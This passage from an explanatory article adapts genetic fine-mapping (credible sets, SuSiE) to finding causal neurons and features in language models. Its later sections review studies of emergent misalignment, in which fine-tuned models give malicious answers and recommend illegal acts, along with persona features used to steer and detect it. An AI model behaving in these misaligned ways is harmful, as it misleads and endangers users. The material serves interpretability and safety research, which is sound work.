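| 2 | 5.8 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Researchers build a 95% credible set by adding variants, highest PIP first, until the total reaches 0.95. Variant 1 has a PIP of 0.76 and variant 2 brings the total above 0.99, so the set is {1, 2}. With four times as many people, the z-scores would roughly double, the PIP of variant 1 would rise to 0.99, and the set would contain only variant 1. If variants 1 and 2 were perfectly correlated, like the two FTO variants, they would have equal PIPs in a sample of any size.

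### Several causes at once

Assuming a single cause can give badly wrong results. Unit C in the earlier example had the strongest association even though it caused nothing, and with enough data this calculation would give it nearly all the probability. *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) introduced SuSiE ("sum of single effects"), a method that allows for several causes. It repeatedly refits each effect, one at a time, to whatever the other effects leave unexplained, and gives each effect its own credible set.

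One of the team's simulations had 1,000 variants, two of them causal. The variant with the strongest association was not causal but correlated with both causes, like unit C. After one round, SuSiE produced a credible set that contained this variant and neither cause. After ten rounds, it had dropped the variant and produced two sets, each containing a cause. One set had three variants and the other had 37, all very strongly correlated.

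Other methods handle near-duplicates less well than SuSiE. Suppose two variables are causes and each has an exact copy. SuSiE is designed to report two sets, each containing a cause and its copy. An L1 probe picks one variable from each pair arbitrarily. The elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties, keeps all four variables. Knockoffs, which Enkhbayar used on SAE features, select none of them, because no single variable is clearly a cause. An L1 probe also tends to keep too many variables if researchers tune it for prediction. *Dissection of a Complex Disease Susceptibility Region Using a Bayesian Stochastic Search* reports that this led to very high false discovery rates in its simulations.

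In real data on how cells from 87 people process RNA, SuSiE found 2,652 credible sets. Of these, 457 contained a single variant, and the median set had seven. In simulations, 90% to 98% of the nominal 95% sets contained a real cause. But the share of causes that appeared in any set fell from 99% when there was one cause to 37% when there were five, because each then explained less of the trait. A variant outside every credible set may therefore still be a cause, and the method will miss most causes of a trait that has many.

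### Experiments after fine-mapping

Geneticists need experiments to choose among the variants in a credible set. In a reporter assay, they place a short piece of DNA containing a variant next to a gene whose activity is easy to measure, and compare that activity between versions of the variant. *Functional dissection of complex trait variants at single-nucleotide resolution* describes a test of 221,412 fine-mapped variants in five cell types, which identified 13,121 (6%) that regulate genes. A low share is expected because a credible set of seven variants with one cause contains six that are not causal.

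Such tests can also miss causes. *Human-genome single nucleotide polymorphisms affecting transcription factor binding* describes an experiment in which only 51 of 3,073 lupus-associated variants changed gene activity, and suggests that the number was low mainly because the researchers used a single cell line. Testing variants one at a time may not be enough either, because about 11% of nearby variants in the larger study interacted with each other, according to Progress Educational Trust's *DNA variants that affect gene activity mapped in human cells*.

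### What carries over to networks

Fine-mapping requires only the association scores, the correlations between units and the sample size. Zou and colleagues show that these give the same result as the full data if the scores and correlations come from the same sample. Geneticists often have to estimate the correlations from the DNA of people outside the study, and *Inferring on Joint Associations From Marginal Associations and a Reference Sample* reports that one common form of conditional analysis can then produce too many false positives. Researchers who study a model have all the activations, so they can avoid this problem by computing the scores and correlations from the same sample.

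Researchers can also separate correlated units by collecting more data. To estimate the separate weights of two units with a correlation of ρ, a joint model needs 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many texts as it would if the units were uncorrelated. It needs about 5 times as many at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 times as many at 0.99, so separating near-duplicates without an intervention takes much more data.

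Three other differences make fine-mapping less reliable in networks:

- Genetic correlations are mostly local, so geneticists can study one short stretch of DNA at a time. The order of neurons within a layer means nothing, and the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B form about 60 billion pairs.
- Joint models assume that the causes are among the measured units. In the example above, the three PIPs add up to 1 by construction. If the real cause were an attention head that nobody had scored, and three neurons merely tracked it, the calculation would still give one of them a PIP of 0.76.
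- Units affect one another. A joint model would give a weight of zero to the earlier layer-5 unit that acted only through a layer-6 unit, although ablating it lowers the behaviour. Fitting the model to one layer at a time avoids this error.

Fine-mapping in a network is mainly useful for reducing the number of interventions. Suppose that 1,000 high-scoring neurons form 100 groups of ten near-duplicates. With 500 prompts per test, ablating every neuron separately takes 500,000 runs. Ablating the 100 groups takes 50,000, and if five groups have an effect, testing their 50 neurons separately takes another 25,000. Group tests can also reveal neurons that compensate for each other when ablated individually, but they can miss groups whose members have opposite effects.

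### The shortlist for emergent misalignment

A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong advice about car maintenance, may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features to search for its causes in GPT-4o.

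They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 prompts, and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had increased their average activation. This increase is a difference in class means, with the original and fine-tuned models as the two classes. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features at the same strength. For the 40 with the largest effect, they tried 15 strengths and chose the highest that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less.

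The team kept ten features that made the original model more misaligned when added and made the misaligned models less misaligned when subtracted. The team chose 40 and ten as cut-offs, so neither is a count of how many of the 1,000 features had an effect. The team used the same 44 prompts to rank the features, select them and measure their effects, which probably inflated the measured effects somewhat.

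The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature that responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. It ranked tenth by activation increase. Three others ranked 31st, 55th and 89th, and the remaining six ranked between 249th and 573rd, so none of the top nine made the final list. The average rank was 229. Ten features drawn at random from the 1,000 would average about 500, and would average 229 or lower less than 1% of the time. Activation increase was therefore somewhat informative about causal effect, even among the 1,000. But a shortlist of 100 would have missed six of the ten, and the team did not steer with the millions of features outside the top 1,000.

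OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, tests the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. This time the top-ranked feature also had the strongest effect, and adding it back brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model. The ten features with the strongest effects also included those ranked 860th and 950th. Many of the features that best restored alignment had little effect when subtracted from the original model, so testing only by subtraction would have missed them.

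In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared two fine-tuned versions of each of four open models, one trained on harmful advice and the other on good advice in the same field. For each model, they listed the 200 features whose activations had shifted most in each direction. They then read descriptions of these features and chose 126 candidates that seemed relevant. Steering with 25 of the 126 (20%) made a model misaligned while keeping its answers coherent.

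They also steered three of the models, each with 50 random features from the same lists. The best coherent misalignment rate for these features averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. Both groups had large activation shifts, so the chosen features' advantage came mainly from reading the descriptions. They tried extra steering strengths on promising features, which gave those features more chances to score well, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

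Among the chosen features, those with larger activation shifts did not tend to have larger steering effects. This seems to conflict with the pattern in GPT-4o, but the team chose only 25 to 39 features per model, so it could easily have missed a correlation of 0.3.

Steering an aligned model shows what a feature can do, which may differ from what it does in a misaligned one. Steering with the strongest feature made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that induced the most misalignment did not consistently realign the models across fields. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) tested necessity more directly by setting ten hand-picked features to zero in misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen. Misalignment fell significantly but did not disappear. Setting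 ten other features from the same shortlist to zero would show how much the choice of features mattered.

### A procedure for language models

The experiments so far suggest a sequence of eight steps, each of which supports a different claim.

1. Label what the model writes, not what it reads. Where possible, compare continuations of the same prompt, and use only activations from before the first unwanted token. A score based on these labels can then support a claim about the model's own behaviour.
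2. Score all units on one part of the data and rescore the best on another. A unit that keeps its score predicts the behaviour, but it may not cause it.
3. Group the units that are strongly correlated, or fit a joint model within each layer. This supports the claim that a group contains information about the behaviour that the other groups lack.
4. Make a shortlist of units with high scores, and add units with high attribution, because a cause can have an AUROC of 0.5. Arora and colleagues found that attribution also works without matched pairs of prompts if activations are compared with zero, which helps with behaviours like toxicity. The units on this list are only candidates.
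5. Intervene on single units and on groups, using new prompts. This shows how much a particular change in activation alters the behaviour.
6. Repeat the intervention on random units, on units with similar activity, and on the closest correlates of the chosen units. The first two comparisons show whether the effect is larger than that of disturbing the model elsewhere. The third shows whether it belongs to the chosen unit or is shared with its near-duplicates.
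7. Vary the dose, measure other behaviours, and try other kinds of prompt. An effect within the unit's normal range supports the claim that the unit contributes in ordinary use. If other abilities stay the same, the effect is specific, and if it appears on new kinds of prompt, it is general.
8. Report the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects. This is the only step that tests the discrimination score itself.

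Step 7 needs more than one measure because a single misalignment score would hide differences between the effects of different features. In the OpenAI study, steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors.

### The correlated-neighbour control

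Random units are usually a weak control for correlation, because most of them have little to do with the behaviour. Cavus and colleagues proposed a stricter test for hallucination neurons, in which the same intervention is applied to the unselected unit that correlates most strongly with each selected one.

Suppose a model writes toxic continuations for 40% of prompts. The table shows how many percentage points an ablation might cut from that rate and what each pattern would suggest.

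| Selected unit | Neighbour | Both together | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 6 | The selected unit contributes and the neighbour is a correlate |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | The search chose the wrong unit of the pair |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | Both contribute separately |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | One acts through the other, or the behaviour needs both |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | Each can replace the other |

If the neighbour is in an earlier layer, ablating it may also change the selected unit. Holding the selected unit at its normal activation while ablating the neighbour would show whether the neighbour has any effect of its own. For a fair comparison, the two units should also contribute similar amounts to the residual stream.

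### Measuring the ranking itself

A rank correlation computed only on shortlisted units cannot reveal causes with low scores, so researchers also need to test units from the rest of the ranking. Suppose they ablate the top 1,000 of 348,160 neurons and find 50 that contribute to toxicity, then ablate 1,000 random neurons from the remainder and find one. Causes are 50 times as common in the shortlist, but a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about 347 causes in the remainder, so the shortlist would contain only 13% of the total. With only one hit, the remainder could plausibly contain anywhere from about ten to nearly 2,000 causes.

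Noise lowers the correlation too. Researchers can estimate how repeatable each ranking is by measuring it on two independent sets of prompts, and then apply a standard correction:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(repeatability of scores × repeatability of effects)

If the observed correlation is 0.10 and the repeatabilities are 0.9 and 0.25, the corrected correlation is 0.21. When the effects are hardly repeatable, the correction becomes unreliable, and it is better to measure the effects on more prompts.

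### When a discrimination score is enough

A correlate can work as well as a cause for detecting a behaviour. The toxic persona feature is good at detecting prompts that tell a model to adopt a character without rules. Its peak activation separated these prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other attempts to get around a model's safeguards with an AUROC of 0.93.

The feature also gave an early warning of emergent misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the model's misalignment score was still zero. But a feature that detects one kind of misbehaviour well can miss another. This one was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written text, even though some of them gave mildly misaligned answers. The OpenAI team thinks those answers came from a different problem, linked to incoherence.

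Even a high AUROC can mean many false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 prompts is an attempt to impose such a character, and that the feature's activations on attempts and on harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 80% of the attempts would also flag about 5% of harmless prompts. In a million prompts, it would catch 800 attempts and raise about 51,000 false alarms. That is far too many for automatic blocking, but the score would still be useful as a first screen, because a slower and more accurate check would then need to examine only about 5% of the prompts.

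A score can serve as a first screen for units. Narrowing 2.1 million features to 1,000 reduces the number of steering experiments by a factor of 2,100, and the order of the shortlist does not matter if researchers test everything on it. A developer who wants to change the model's behaviour by ablating a unit, or by training the model to keep the unit's activation low, still needs the results of those experiments.
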